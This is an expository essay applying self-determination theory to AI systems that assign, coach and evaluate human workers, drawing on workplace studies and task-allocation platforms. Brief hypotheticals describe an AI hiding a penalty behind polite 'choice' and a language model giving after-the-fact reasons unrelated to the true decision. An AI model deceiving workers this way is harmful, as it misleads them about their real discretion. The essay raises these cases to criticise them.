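# Autonomy-supportive and controlling styles in AI systems that direct human work

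## Self-determination theory and the three ways an AI directs work

Companies now use AI systems to assign people tasks, advise them as they work, and judge the results, as supervisors used to do. An AI system that does any of these things has a directive role, which it can fill in different styles. Psychologists have studied such styles for decades. Much of this work belongs to self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. According to the theory, people do best when they can satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Researchers in this tradition distinguish an autonomy-supportive style from a controlling one. A supportive director takes people's views into account, gives reasons, offers real choice and avoids pressure. A controlling director uses threats, guilt, unexplained commands, or rewards as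 leverage. The research concerns human teachers, sports coaches, parents and managers, so applying it to software takes some care.

### One instruction, four versions

Suppose a woman answers customer messages for an online shop and approves refunds herself. The shop has discovered that it sometimes refunds customers for parcels the warehouse has already refunded. The AI system that supervises her queue has to tell her to check the warehouse record before she approves any refund over $50.

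The AI could do so in a controlling way: "You must check the warehouse record before every refund over $50. The rest of your team already manages this, and you are letting them down. Anyone who skips a check loses the monthly bonus." She learns exactly what to do but not why, and the AI pressures her with shame and the threat of losing her bonus.

A supportive version can be just as exact: "From Monday, please check the warehouse record before approving any refund over $50. Last month the shop paid forty customers twice. The check takes about a minute, which is unwelcome when the queue is long. You can do it while the customer waits or write back later, whichever suits you. If the record is missing, approve the refund and leave a note. Are there cases where this rule would work badly?" The rule is just as mandatory as before, but she knows its purpose, has some choice in how she follows it,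 and can raise problems with it.

A permissive and vague version would be "Some refunds have been going wrong lately. Handle the bigger ones however you think best." This puts no pressure on her, but she isn't told what has gone wrong, which refunds count as big, or what a good decision would look like.

Finally, the AI might write, "If you have a moment, you might like to check the warehouse record before larger refunds. It's entirely up to you!" The wording is polite, but the choice is false. The scheduling software counts every skipped check against her and gives her fewer of the shifts she wants, and nobody has told her this.

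### The three needs and the range of motivation

Self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness for growth and well-being, whether or not they say they want them. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence of being effective at what one does, and relatedness of connection with other people. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) treats these needs as universal. A need can go unmet, or someone can actively frustrate it, which is worse. *Need-supportive and Need-thwarting Socialization* (Aelterman and Vansteenkiste, 2023) describes frustrated autonomy as a sense of obligation and inner conflict, frustrated competence as a sense of failure, and frustrated relatedness as loneliness and exclusion. An AI that never asks the support worker's opinion may leave her need for autonomy unmet, while one that shames her in front of her team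 actively frustrates her needs.

Many older theories treated motivation as a quantity, of which a person has more or less. Deci and Ryan's theory is mainly about its kind. The kinds run from outside pressure to interest in the activity itself, and the refund check can illustrate all of them:

- External regulation: she checks the record to keep her bonus.
- Introjected regulation: she checks because she would feel guilty or look bad if she didn't. The pressure now comes from inside her, but it is still pressure.
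- Identified regulation: she checks because she agrees that double payments are worth preventing.
- Integrated regulation: she agrees, and has also squared the check with other things she cares about, such as answering customers quickly.
- Intrinsic motivation: she enjoys working out what happened to a parcel.

Amotivation falls outside the range. In this state, she has no drive to do the check because she sees no value in it or doubts that she can do it properly.

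Identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation count as autonomous, while external and introjected regulation count as controlled. Internalisation is the process by which a person adopts an outside demand as her own. Ryan and Deci point out that even a fully internalised reason does not turn into intrinsic interest. The support worker may never find warehouse records interesting, but she doesn't need to in order to work willingly. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, argue that people can do extrinsically motivated work with full willingness when they understand what the job is for, feel some ownership of how they do it, and get clear feedback and support. They also reject the view, which critics have attributed to them, that all extrinsic motivation is bad. The effect of a reward depends on what it means to the recipient. On this account,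 a salary is not controlling merely because people work for it, but a bonus that depends on each refund check easily could be.

People usually act from several of these motives at once, and some researchers combine them into a single score, the relative autonomy index. Researchers disagree about whether the motives lie along one line. Chemolli and Gagné found that answers to a work-motivation questionnaire did not fit a one-dimensional statistical model. Deci and colleagues reply that they never expected such a fit, because each motive has qualities of its own. They claim only that the motives can be ordered from less to more autonomous. That weaker claim is enough for judging the four refund messages, but it is also a reason to be wary of any study that reduces a worker's motivation to one number.

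### Autonomy is different from independence

In self-determination theory, a worker is autonomous when she endorses what she is doing, even if a boss directs her. In everyday speech, the word usually means that the boss leaves her alone. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) explains that autonomy literally means regulation by the self, and that its opposite, heteronomy, is regulation that a person does not endorse. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan distinguish autonomy from freedom, independence, free will and individualism, which people often confuse with it.

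A person can rely on others and still be autonomous. *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom* (Patzak and Zhang, 2025) defines independence as functioning without relying on anyone's help, and notes that an autonomous student may choose to rely on other people. If the support worker hands a difficult refund to the AI because she wants a second opinion, she is briefly less independent but just as autonomous. If the AI refuses to advise her and tells her to sort it out alone, she is fully independent but may feel that she has no choice.

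She can also follow the warehouse rule willingly if she accepts its purpose, much as drivers accept traffic lights. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that an AI respects people's autonomy by asking nothing of them.

### What each style consists of

Researchers at first placed autonomy support and control at opposite ends of one scale. Aelterman and Vansteenkiste explain that this changed because a manager can fail to offer choices without threatening anyone, and some managers offer choices and make threats in the same week. The single scale also had no obvious place for structure (clear goals, expectations and feedback) or its absence.

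In *Toward an Integrative and Fine-Grained Insight in Motivating and Demotivating Teaching Styles*, Aelterman, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2018) proposed a model of four teaching styles: autonomy support, structure, control and chaos. A later chapter by Aelterman and Vansteenkiste applies the model to managers as well and divides each style into two approaches. The behaviours below come from that chapter, and the last column applies them to the refund rule.

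| Style | Approach | What the director does | With the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | Participative | Asks for input, offers meaningful choices | Asks where the rule would work badly |
| Autonomy support | Attuning | Gives reasons that matter to the person, accepts complaints, allows people their own pace | Explains the double payments and admits that the check is a nuisance |
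| Structure | Guiding | Helps when needed, goes through the steps, reviews mistakes constructively | Works through the first few checks with her |
| Structure | Clarifying | States expectations openly and follows progress | Gives the $50 limit and the starting date |
| Control | Demanding | Commands, allows no contradiction, threatens sanctions | Threatens her bonus |
| Control | Domineering | Induces guilt and shame, attacks the person | Tells her that she is letting the team down |
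| Chaos | Abandoning | Gives up on people, ignores their difficulties, drops agreed rules when they resist | Stops answering her questions about the rule |
| Chaos | Awaiting | Holds back direction and waits to see what happens | Tells her to do whatever she thinks best |

The four styles differ along two dimensions. The first is how far the director supports or frustrates the other person's needs. Autonomy support and structure support those needs, while control and chaos frustrate them. The second is directiveness, or how much the director takes the lead. Structure and control are both highly directive, while autonomy support and chaos leave more of the initiative to the other person. A clear order therefore need not be controlling. The threatening refund message and the supportive one are about equally directive, since each sets the same rule with the same limit, but they affect the worker's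 needs differently. Patzak and Zhang describe structure as building a person's sense of competence, and control as taking it away.

In *When teachers learn how to provide classroom structure in an autonomy-supportive way*, Cheon, Reeve and Vansteenkiste (2020) say that a teacher can deliver any element of structure, whether a rule, a goal, a schedule or a correction, either supportively or with pressure. Their example is a classroom rule about respectful language. The teacher first asks whether the insults bother the students, then explains what the rule is for, concedes that few of their classmates do what it requires, and suggests a sentence they might try. The supportive refund message includes counterparts to most of these steps, since it gives a reason, admits that the check is unwelcome, and leaves some choice over how to do it. It ends with the question about bad cases, but an AI following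 Cheon and colleagues closely would also have asked something like it before announcing the rule.

Patzak and Zhang found that some publications treat autonomy support and structure as opposites, some as much the same thing, and others as separate but mutually helpful. Jang, Reeve and Deci (2010), in *Engaging students in learning activities*, took the last position and expected students to be most engaged when a teacher supplied plenty of both. The idea that they are opposites seems to come from equating autonomy support with leaving people to themselves, which the four-style model classes as chaos. Treating them as one thing is more defensible, because attuning and guiding managers behave rather alike. But the distinction is useful to someone designing an AI system, who can remove the reasons from the refund message and keep the rule, or remove the rule and keep the friendly tone.

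A director can easily slip from one style into another by accident. Aelterman and Vansteenkiste warn that an invitation to choose can feel chaotic to someone who lacks the skill or information to choose well, and that a manager's well-meant list of expectations can feel coercive. They put more weight on how the recipient perceives the style than on what the director intended, so a company cannot determine its system's style just by reading the message templates.

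Two parts of the model are harder to apply to software. Aelterman and Vansteenkiste define each style by an attitude as well as by behaviours, and autonomy support begins with curiosity about the other person. Observers can check whether an AI asks questions and uses the answers, but it is much harder to establish whether it asks out of anything like curiosity. Aelterman and Vansteenkiste also leave relatedness largely outside the four-style model, for later research, so the model offers little guidance on how having a program as a supervisor affects a worker's sense of connection.

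### Assigning, coaching and evaluating

An AI that directs work assigns, coaches, and evaluates. Assigning means deciding who does which task, when, and under what rules, such as when the AI routes a complaint to the support worker or imposes the warehouse check. Coaching means helping her while she works, for instance by suggesting a reply or showing her how to read a warehouse record. Evaluating means judging her work, such as when the AI scores her refunds at the end of the week or recommends her for promotion.

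Each activity strains a different need. Assigning work most directly affects what a worker may choose. Coaching affects her competence, since help can build her skill or do the task for her. Evaluating attaches consequences to the work, so a politely worded instruction can carry a hidden penalty. A system often does all three within minutes, and it may be supportive in one and controlling in another.

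Fixed-rule software follows conditions that a programmer wrote, such as "send refunds over $50 to a supervisor". Whether its style is supportive or controlling depends on those rules and on the wording people chose for its messages. Predictive systems use past data to estimate, for example, which worker will settle a complaint fastest, and they allocate or rate work accordingly. They may produce a score without a reason the worker could use, which makes it hard to give her the explanation that a supportive style calls for. Both kinds are common in algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, rate or dismiss workers.

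A language-model manager is an AI agent that directs workers in ordinary conversation. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It writes each message anew, so its style can vary between workers and from hour to hour. It can also easily give reasons when a worker asks why, but those reasons may not be the true ones. For example, if a predictive score determined a worker's shifts and a language model wrote the explanation afterwards, the explanation may sound plausible but have little to do with the decision.

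### Four outcomes to keep apart

Whether a style is good for the person being directed depends on whether one measures felt autonomy or actual discretion. Felt autonomy is how free and self-directed she reports feeling, usually on a questionnaire. Bradshaw and Ryan consider a few such questions often effective, but caution that they cannot capture everything the theory means by autonomy. Actual discretion is what she can decide, refuse or change without penalty.

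Research on human managers contains a similar division. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes job autonomy, the extent to which workers control how and when they do their tasks, from perceived autonomy, which can also come from a leader's manner. Actual discretion is somewhat broader than job autonomy because it includes the power to refuse.

The polite refund message with the hidden penalty shows why both felt autonomy and discretion need to be measured. As long as the worker doesn't know about the shifts, she may feel entirely free and rate her supervisor as supportive on a questionnaire. But she has little discretion, because she is penalized for skipping the check. The supportive message also limits her discretion, but it does so openly, so she can object. Limiting her discretion doesn't always wrong her, but misleading her about the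 limit does, and measuring felt autonomy alone would not reveal the deception.

The remaining two outcomes concern how well she does the job. Performance with the AI is the quality and speed of her work while the system is helping. Unaided performance is how well she does the same task without it. Suppose the AI flags every parcel that the warehouse has already refunded. Her error rate might fall to almost nothing, but her employer would have to switch the flags off and watch her work to find out whether she could still spot a double payment without them.

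## What a directing style changes in motivation, performance and learning

Employees who describe their managers as supportive also tend to report being satisfied, motivated and fairly free of stress. It is harder to show that the manager's style causes any of this, and harder still to show that it makes people better at their jobs. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires filled in by people with human managers. A few studies intervene, either by training some of the managers or by changing only the wording of an instruction.

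### Repair technicians and their managers

In *Self-Determination in a Work Organization*, Deci, Connell and Ryan (1989) applied self-determination theory to a company, a setting the theory's researchers had not studied before. They studied 23 managers in the service division of an office-machine corporation and the technicians who reported to them. Each manager had about 18 technicians, who spent nearly all their time on the road repairing machines. A technician typically saw the manager briefly once a week to hand in a time card, and the team met about once a month.

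The researchers measured style by giving the managers eight short descriptions of a problem with a subordinate, each with four possible responses. In the most supportive response, the manager listens and encourages the subordinate to decide what to do. In the most controlling one, the manager imposes a solution and backs it with rewards or punishments. The managers rated how closely each response matched what they would do, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. The technicians answered a separate questionnaire about their work.

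The researchers did this three times in thirteen months. By the first round, the company had cut jobs and frozen pay, and the managers' style did not correlate significantly with any of the 15 things the technicians reported. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) By the second round, the company had announced an end to the pay freeze, and style correlated with two measures, both of trust in the corporation. In the third round, it correlated with eight, including feeling free of pressure (.61), satisfaction with opportunities to give input (.71) and general satisfaction (.69).

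Those last figures are high, but they come from only 15 teams. By the usual formula, a correlation of .69 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .3 to .9. The eight measures also overlap, since a technician who is content with one part of the job tends to be content with others.

The study's questionnaire included three items about freedom on the job, which the researchers had to drop because the answers were inconsistent with one another. Interviews with some of the technicians showed that some had taken the items to mean that their manager allowed them autonomy, and others that their manager neglected them. Measures of felt autonomy under an AI supervisor could have the same problem, since a worker told to handle refunds however she thinks best might give a high rating because she feels autonomous or because she feels neglected.

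### What the larger surveys found

Slemp and colleagues pooled 83 samples with 32,870 workers in their 2018 meta-analysis. They included only studies in which workers, not leaders, rated how supportive the leaders were. They also corrected the correlations below for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which makes them slightly higher than the raw ones.

| Measure | Correlation with perceived autonomy support |
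|---|---|
| Need for autonomy satisfied | .57 |
| Need for relatedness satisfied | .46 |
| Need for competence satisfied | .42 |
| Job satisfaction | .56 |
| General well-being | .46 |
| Intrinsic motivation | .38 |
| Identified regulation | .31 |
| Introjected regulation | −.04 |
| External regulation | .00 |
| Amotivation | −.31 |
| Psychological distress | −.33 |
| Intention to leave | −.40 |
| Work performance | .25 |

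The figures for motivation follow the order the theory predicts. Workers with supportive leaders report more interest in the work and more agreement with its purpose, but they are neither more nor less likely to say they work for rewards or out of guilt.

The figure for performance combines two different results. The correlation between perceived support and performance was .35 in the seven samples where workers rated their own performance, and .15 in the seven that used ratings by supervisors or peers, or objective records. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived support and performance share about 12 percent of their variation in the first group and 2 percent in the second. The correlation was also lower in unpublished studies than in published ones (.16 against .31), although the margins of error overlap. An employer who hopes that a more supportive style will raise output should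 expect something closer to the lower numbers.

Hagger and McAnally Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, gathered 192 studies with 93,552 participants. They also criticised the earlier analysis for borrowing some of its correlations from another meta-analysis and for not reporting the indirect effects that its account of the mechanism depended on. Their own model supports the chain the theory proposes, in which support satisfies needs, satisfied needs go with autonomous motivation, and autonomous motivation goes with engagement, satisfaction and performance. But it contains a result they did not predict. Once the model accounts for the other motives, people who work for external reasons such as pay or avoiding criticism report more burnout and slightly better performance. The effect on performance is weak and concerns workers' motives, not their managers' behaviour,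 but it is a reason not to assume that pressure always shows up as bad work.

### What workers' own ratings can show

Suppose the woman who handles refunds for the online shop fills in a survey at the end of a pleasant week. Her good mood may lead her to rate her supervisor as understanding, her job as interesting and her own work as good. After a bad week, she may rate all three lower. Across hundreds of workers, such moods would produce a correlation between supportive supervision and job satisfaction even if supervisors had no influence on satisfaction. Researchers call this shared method variance, and it could explain the gap between self-rated performance and other measures of performance by inflating the results.

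The direction of influence is also uncertain. Slemp and colleagues acknowledge that a manager may give more freedom to people who are already motivated. The manager's style and the workers' motivation may also both depend on something else, such as a profitable year in which nobody is under much pressure. Measuring style first and satisfaction some months later helps a little, but 157 of the 192 studies in Hagger and McAnally Star's collection took all their measurements on one occasion. Pooling such studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share.

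A tendency among workers to agree with every statement on a questionnaire doesn't explain the correlations. If it did, perceived support would also correlate positively with external regulation and amotivation, and it doesn't. In the 1989 study, managers described their own style and technicians described their own satisfaction, so one person's mood doesn't explain the results. The study can't settle whether the managers' style affected the technicians' satisfaction or the reverse.

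Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) introduce a later meta-analysis, which covers parents, teachers, friends and bosses, by calling supportive behaviour a core determinant of motivation, well-being and performance. The workplace surveys make this plausible for motivation and well-being, but much less so for performance.

### Trials that train managers

The 1989 study also tested whether training managers to change their style would change anything for their staff. A consultant spent 13 days at one branch, mostly teaching its managers to leave room for initiative, give feedback without controlling language, and recognise how things looked to their subordinates. Managers at two other branches waited for their training. The trained managers' average score for supportiveness rose from 51.5 to 63.5, while the other managers' fell from 56.5 to 54.0. However, the scores came from managers' answers to hypothetical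 problems, and after 13 days with the consultant, the trained managers could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

Among the technicians, only one of 16 measures improved at the trained branch relative to the others, about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold of significance. Deci and colleagues had expected this because technicians and managers seldom met. By the last round, technicians reported more trust in the corporation and more satisfaction with their prospects, but all three branches had been trained by then, so no untrained group remained for comparison.

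The company's own attitude survey gave a more favourable result. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction rose from 3.31 to 3.48 at two trained branches and fell from 3.65 to 3.44 at two untrained ones. Because the trained branches started lower and the two groups finished almost level, some of the change may be regression toward the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average. Deci and colleagues acknowledge this but think the change is too large for regression to explain all of it. They did not measure performance and named it as a question for later research.

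Later trials have not filled the gap. Slemp and colleagues describe a trial by Hardré and Reeve in which managers became more supportive within five weeks and their employees became more motivated and engaged, but Slemp and colleagues note that the trial was small. Slemp, Lee and Mossman (2021) wrote that nobody had yet brought together the workplace trials based on the theory, and set out to do so.

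*Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* (2025) describes a one-day workshop for 22 managers at a small government agency in Canada. Six weeks later, their subordinates reported fewer threats, guilt-inducing remarks and similar behaviours from them, and said that their own needs were better satisfied. Neither group's motivation for work changed significantly. The study had no control group, so other events at the agency during the two-month study could account for the improvements. The drop in bad behaviour is interesting because most surveys ask only about good behaviour. For an AI system, removing threats from its messages might be easier than adding warmth, and workers might notice the change more easily.

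### Experiments that change the wording

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of what a manager says, whereas a manager who attends a workshop may change in many ways at once. In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone tested three elements of a supportive request: a meaningful reason, an acknowledgement of how the person feels about the task, and language that conveys choice. All three helped people internalise the request. The researchers judged this by how people later regulated their own behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about feelings.

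The experiment concerned willingness and did not show whether people learn a skill better when the instructions are supportive. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) reviewed laboratory and field studies and concluded that autonomous motivation is associated with high-quality learning. OPTIMAL theory, an influential account in research on movement skills, predicts that supportive practice conditions, including the wording of instructions, improve both performance and learning.

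St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, tested that prediction on 156 students, after preregistering their hypotheses and planned analysis. The students learned to stack twelve plastic cups into three pyramids and collapse them as fast as possible. After five baseline trials, they practised 30 times and saw their time after each attempt. They returned the next day for five more trials without feedback.

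Before the first, eleventh and twenty-first practice trials, each student heard a recorded instruction. Half heard a supportive version, in which the speaker asked whether they were ready, offered "some hints", acknowledged that they might feel unsure, and let them begin when they wished. The other half heard a controlling version with the same information about the cups, in which the speaker said "do what I tell you to do" and warned them against trying it any other way. Because the instructions were recorded, the experimenter's manner could not vary between students.

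The supportive wording made the students feel slightly more autonomous, by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 in an earlier meta-analysis by Su and Reeve. The two groups did not differ in how competent they felt or how much they enjoyed the task. Both groups became faster with practice. On the second day, the supportive group averaged 9.86 seconds and the controlling group 10.04 after adjustment for starting level, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Students who felt more autonomous were no faster than the others.

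Wording may still have a small effect on learning. St. Germain and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit of at least 0.4 standard deviations would matter, then tested whether they could rule one out. They narrowly could not, because the data were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of 0.43. Supportive wording also seemed to help the slowest students and controlling wording the fastest, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

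In an earlier experiment by Hooyman and colleagues (2014), people learning a modified cricket bowl were clearly more accurate, both in practice and later, when they heard supportive instructions. St. Germain and colleagues point out that these instructions also told people to deliver the ball like a windmill, and that such analogies are known to help by themselves. The other two groups didn't hear the analogy. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also reliably detect only a very large effect. For these reasons, the newer result deserves more weight.

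The 2025 workplace research also included an experiment on wording, in which 374 American employees played short word-search games online. Before playing, they read instructions meant to support or thwart one of the three needs, or neutral instructions. All six groups given supportive or thwarting instructions reported less controlled motivation than the neutral group. People who read a message meant to frustrate a particular need also reported less frustration of that need than the neutral group did. *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* treats the drop in controlled motivation as a success for the intervention. But the drop followed both kinds of message, so it can hardly be due to the difference between them. A more modest conclusion is that people may not read a few lines of text on a web page as their author intended.

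### Whether a supportive tone protects skill

In the cup-stacking experiment, the students who had felt more autonomous had learned no more than the others, as measured by a test on the second day. They took the test without feedback, so it is a simple measure of unaided performance. The result doesn't support the idea that an AI coach will preserve employees' skills so long as it speaks to them respectfully. A designer therefore can't use a rise in felt autonomy as evidence that people are keeping or gaining skill.

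St. Germain and colleagues note that their supportive instructions contained only some of the elements that researchers recommend. The instructions avoided controlling language, acknowledged negative feelings and appealed to the students' own motivation, but they lacked a meaningful reason for the task and real choices, two of the three elements in the 1994 experiment. So the result counts against a supportive tone by itself, but is weaker evidence about a style that also includes reasons and choices. Still, offering choice might not improve learning. Several large experiments failed to confirm what researchers had believed for several years, that people learn movements better when they control some part of their practice. After McKay and colleagues corrected for publication bias, their estimates of the benefit ranged from slightly negative to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

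The other reason is that every student practised exactly 30 times. If a supportive style helps people learn, it probably does so by keeping them practising when nobody makes them, and a fixed number of trials rules this out. The 1994 experiment suggests that people who receive a reason and some choice keep regulating their own behaviour afterwards. Together, the two findings make it plausible that a supportive coach protects skill by keeping people willing to practise, but neither experiment tests the whole argument. The argument also holds only if the person still has something to practise. If an AI finds every double payment for a support worker, she gets no practice at finding them, even if its style is supportive.

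### Culture and low-skilled work

Critics of self-determination theory have long suspected that it treats a Western preference for individual choice as a universal human need. They think people in more collectivist societies may expect a manager to give orders and feel no worse for it. The theory's proponents reply that this confuses autonomy with independence. They accept that a worker may willingly follow orders out of loyalty to the group, but they expect pressure and shame to harm that worker like anyone else.

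Slemp and colleagues' data fit the reply. A leader's support correlated with satisfaction of the need for autonomy at .57 in individualist countries and .54 in collectivist ones, and they found no reliable differences for the other needs, well-being or distress. But the collectivist figures for the three needs come from only six samples with 1,428 people, and they warn that many samples included people of mixed ethnic origin, which could hide a difference.

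Hagger and McAnally Star had many more studies, 48 of them from collectivist countries. They also expected to find no difference, but the total effect of supportive leadership on outcomes such as satisfaction and engagement was larger in individualist countries. Autonomous motivation was related to those outcomes about equally in both groups. The difference came from how strongly support was related to satisfied needs, and satisfied needs to autonomous motivation. Hagger and McAnally Star suspect that wealth is partly responsible, since the individualist countries in their collection were often also among the ten largest economies, where employers may have more money to train managers.

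This weakens the claim that a supportive style works equally well everywhere, though it doesn't show that the style is useless anywhere. It also doesn't establish what counts as support in a given workplace. An AI manager that asks every worker for her opinion before giving an instruction may seem considerate in one workplace and unsure of its job in another. A designer can't learn from the pooled studies which reaction to expect, because they record whether workers felt supported and not what the manager said to them.

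A similar objection is that people in low-skilled and insecure jobs, who worry about the rent, care about pay and steady hours and have little use for a boss who acknowledges their feelings. The best evidence for this is the first round of the 1989 study. While pay and jobs were under threat, having a supportive manager made no measurable difference to the technicians. Deci and colleagues consider two explanations. The need for security may come before the need for self-determination, as in Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Or the need for autonomy may have been as strong as ever, but the differences between managers were too small to matter beside what top management was doing. The results don't show which explanation is right. The later correlations appeared after conditions had improved and after the training had begun, so either change, or both, could explain them.

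The technicians were skilled, however, and there is less evidence from low-skilled workers. Yong, Roche and Sutton (2019), in *Training and maintaining autonomy-supportive supervisory style in low-skilled occupations*, studied 44 supervisors and 240 employees in New Zealand. They concluded that supervisors in such jobs can learn a supportive style, but that pressure from the organisation and the behaviour of more senior managers can weaken it. The study does not show that the style does as much good in low-skilled work as elsewhere. The theorists can also cite the 1994 experiment, because giving reasons and acknowledging feelings is meant for tasks that people would not choose for their own sake, and low-skilled jobs include many such tasks.

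Both explanations of the technicians' indifference imply that polite wording from an AI system is a poor substitute for secure hours when the system also assigns shifts. A worker who is afraid of losing shifts will probably focus on next week's schedule rather than on how kindly an instruction is worded.

### From human managers to machines

In all of these studies, the direction came from a person, or from text and recordings that a person had prepared. None compared the effects of attributing the same supportive or controlling message to an AI and to a person, so they can't establish whether people feel more or less pressure from a machine, or whether they are more likely to resist its commands. They do contain some clues about how much the effects depend on who is speaking.

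Some of these findings suggest that a close relationship is unnecessary. Slemp and colleagues compared support from a worker's direct supervisor with support from more distant sources, such as senior leaders or the general atmosphere of the organisation. Both kinds of support had almost identical correlations with the three needs. For autonomy the correlations were .57 and .59, although only three samples covered distant support for that need. The cup-stackers also felt more autonomous after hearing only a recorded voice.

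Other evidence indicates that the speaker's role matters. In *Whose autonomy support is more effective?*, Jungert, Schattke and colleagues (2020) asked 495 workers to imagine a manager or co-worker making a supportive or thwarting request in an office or a restaurant. People expected to feel more intrinsically motivated after a supportive request, but the manager's support was more effective in the office and the co-worker's was more effective in the restaurant. Jungert and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that office workers are used to direction from above while restaurant staff depend more on one another. The participants only imagined these scenes, and may feel differently on a real shift. Still, if the effect of a request depends on whether a manager or a co-worker makes it, there is no reason to assume that the same request from an AI would have the same effect as one from either.

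Some elements of each style probably transfer to AI better than others. A true and relevant reason is just as informative from software, and a threat to withhold a bonus is just as serious if the system can carry it out. Sympathy and shame seem to depend more on coming from a person. The cup-stacking recording included the line "I understand that you might feel a little hesitant", which some people would find hollow from a program. An AI's claim that a worker is letting her team down might also hurt less than a supervisor's, unless she thinks her team will see it. A language model may have an advantage over a recording because it can adapt what it says. St. Germain and colleagues suspect that their instructions had a weak effect partly because students heard the same words three times, while a real coach would have adapted them.

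Researchers could test these guesses by giving workers the same instructions in a supportive or a controlling version and telling half of each group that the instructions come from an AI. They would need to record whether people comply and how they perform unaided, as well as how free they feel. They should also let people decide when to stop practising, since the cup-stacking experiment could not show whether a supportive style keeps them practising.

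## Assigning work: how much choice a task-allocation system leaves

Task-allocation software spread first through ride-hailing, delivery and freelance platforms, and other employers now use it to plan lorry routes, shifts and warehouse picking. How much choice a worker actually has depends more on the system's settings than on its tone, and many of those settings take effect before she receives an offer.

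### From the order to the doorstep

Suppose Nadia delivers parcels by bicycle for a platform, and a customer places an order. The software gathers data about the parcel and the couriers nearby, such as where they are, how fast they usually ride and how often they accept offers. In a review of research on algorithms at work, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) report that most workers don't fully understand what data employers collect about them, how employers use it, or how to contest it. Nadia has more discretion if she can add her own data, for instance that she has to finish by three or can't carry heavy parcels upstairs. If the system relies only on her past behaviour, a week of illness may look like a lack of interest.

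The software then matches the parcel to a courier. It might choose the nearest one, the one with the fastest predicted time, or one at random. It could also give some weight to what couriers want, with almost no loss of efficiency when two of them are equally close. The matching rule also affects whether the platform can give Nadia a reason she can check, such as "You were the nearest."

Next, Nadia sees an offer. If it includes the pay, destination and weight, she can judge whether she wants the job. Kellogg and colleagues describe how Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the ride, so drivers could hardly tell whether a trip would be profitable. A menu of jobs gives her more choice than a single offer, provided the jobs really differ. Some food-delivery platforms let couriers choose among shifts and orders but showed them only some of what was available, and the couriers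 didn't fully understand what was missing.

Nadia also needs time to answer. With two minutes she can look at a map, but with a few seconds she will probably accept out of habit. Uber and Lyft both used forward dispatch, which sent drivers their next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause it, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted another ride. Under this system Nadia would have to keep asking for breaks, whereas she would get them by default if the platform sent jobs only when she requested them.

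After a courier accepts a delivery, the software may give her only an address and a deadline, or it may dictate the order of her stops and every turn. If she declines or takes too long to respond, it may just offer the parcel to someone else, or it may also send her fewer offers in future. Workers can also lose opportunities by being inactive. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, hid the profiles of people who hadn't worked for 30 days, so clients couldn't find them.

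Generous settings at one point don't make up for harsh ones at another. Nadia may see full details of four jobs and have ten minutes to think, but if she will lose next week's shifts by declining all four, she has little real choice.

### Recommendations that work like orders

Kellogg and colleagues divide algorithmic direction into recommending and restricting. Software recommends when it offers suggestions that steer workers towards the decision the employer prefers, and restricts when it limits the information they see or the actions they can take. Employers did both long before algorithms, using assembly lines to set the pace of work and rulebooks to prescribe how it was done. Kellogg and colleagues think software differs because it can find patterns nobody wrote down as a rule, and can instantly change what a worker sees without her noticing.

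Whether recommending tasks is more supportive than assigning them depends on what happens to people who disagree. In a telecommunications company that Pachidi and colleagues studied, a machine-learning model told salespeople which customers to approach. The salespeople couldn't see why, and the suggestions often contradicted their own judgement about who would buy. Since they were paid partly on commission, they pretended to follow the model and carried on as before. The company eventually fired many of them.

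Even a mild penalty can discourage people from departing from a system's recommendation. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director told them that once the system has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues therefore count a system as a manager if people normally have to follow its output or justify departing from it, whatever the company calls it. This is a useful test of discretion because it doesn't depend on how the recommendation is worded. A company could make the output more like a real recommendation by letting people depart from it without explanation, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

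An organization can also have a good reason to let software take over a decision. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used an algorithm to decide which messages the volunteers should see first. It found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to indicate that someone needed emergency help. By moving such messages up the queue, the charity cut the response time for people at high risk from 120 seconds to 39. The counsellors had less control over the order of their work, but the charity could give them a reason that most of them would presumably accept.

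### Ten deliveries

How much efficiency an employer loses by offering choice depends on what workers may choose. Suppose Nadia and another courier, Tom, have ten parcels to deliver along a straight road with the depot in the middle. Five addresses are east of the depot, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 km, and five are west of it at the same distances. Each courier takes three minutes to cycle a kilometre, spends four minutes at each door, and returns to the depot.

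The quickest plan sends one of them east and the other west. Each rides 10 km in 30 minutes and spends 20 minutes at doors, so together they work for 100 minutes. The table compares that plan with four ways of giving them some choice.

| What the couriers decide | Combined distance | Combined working time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 km | 100 minutes |
| Who goes east and who goes west | 20 km | 100 minutes |
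| Which doors to visit on the way out and which on the way back | 20 km | 100 minutes |
| To exchange the two nearest addresses | 24 km | 112 minutes |
| To exchange the two farthest addresses | 36 km | 148 minutes |

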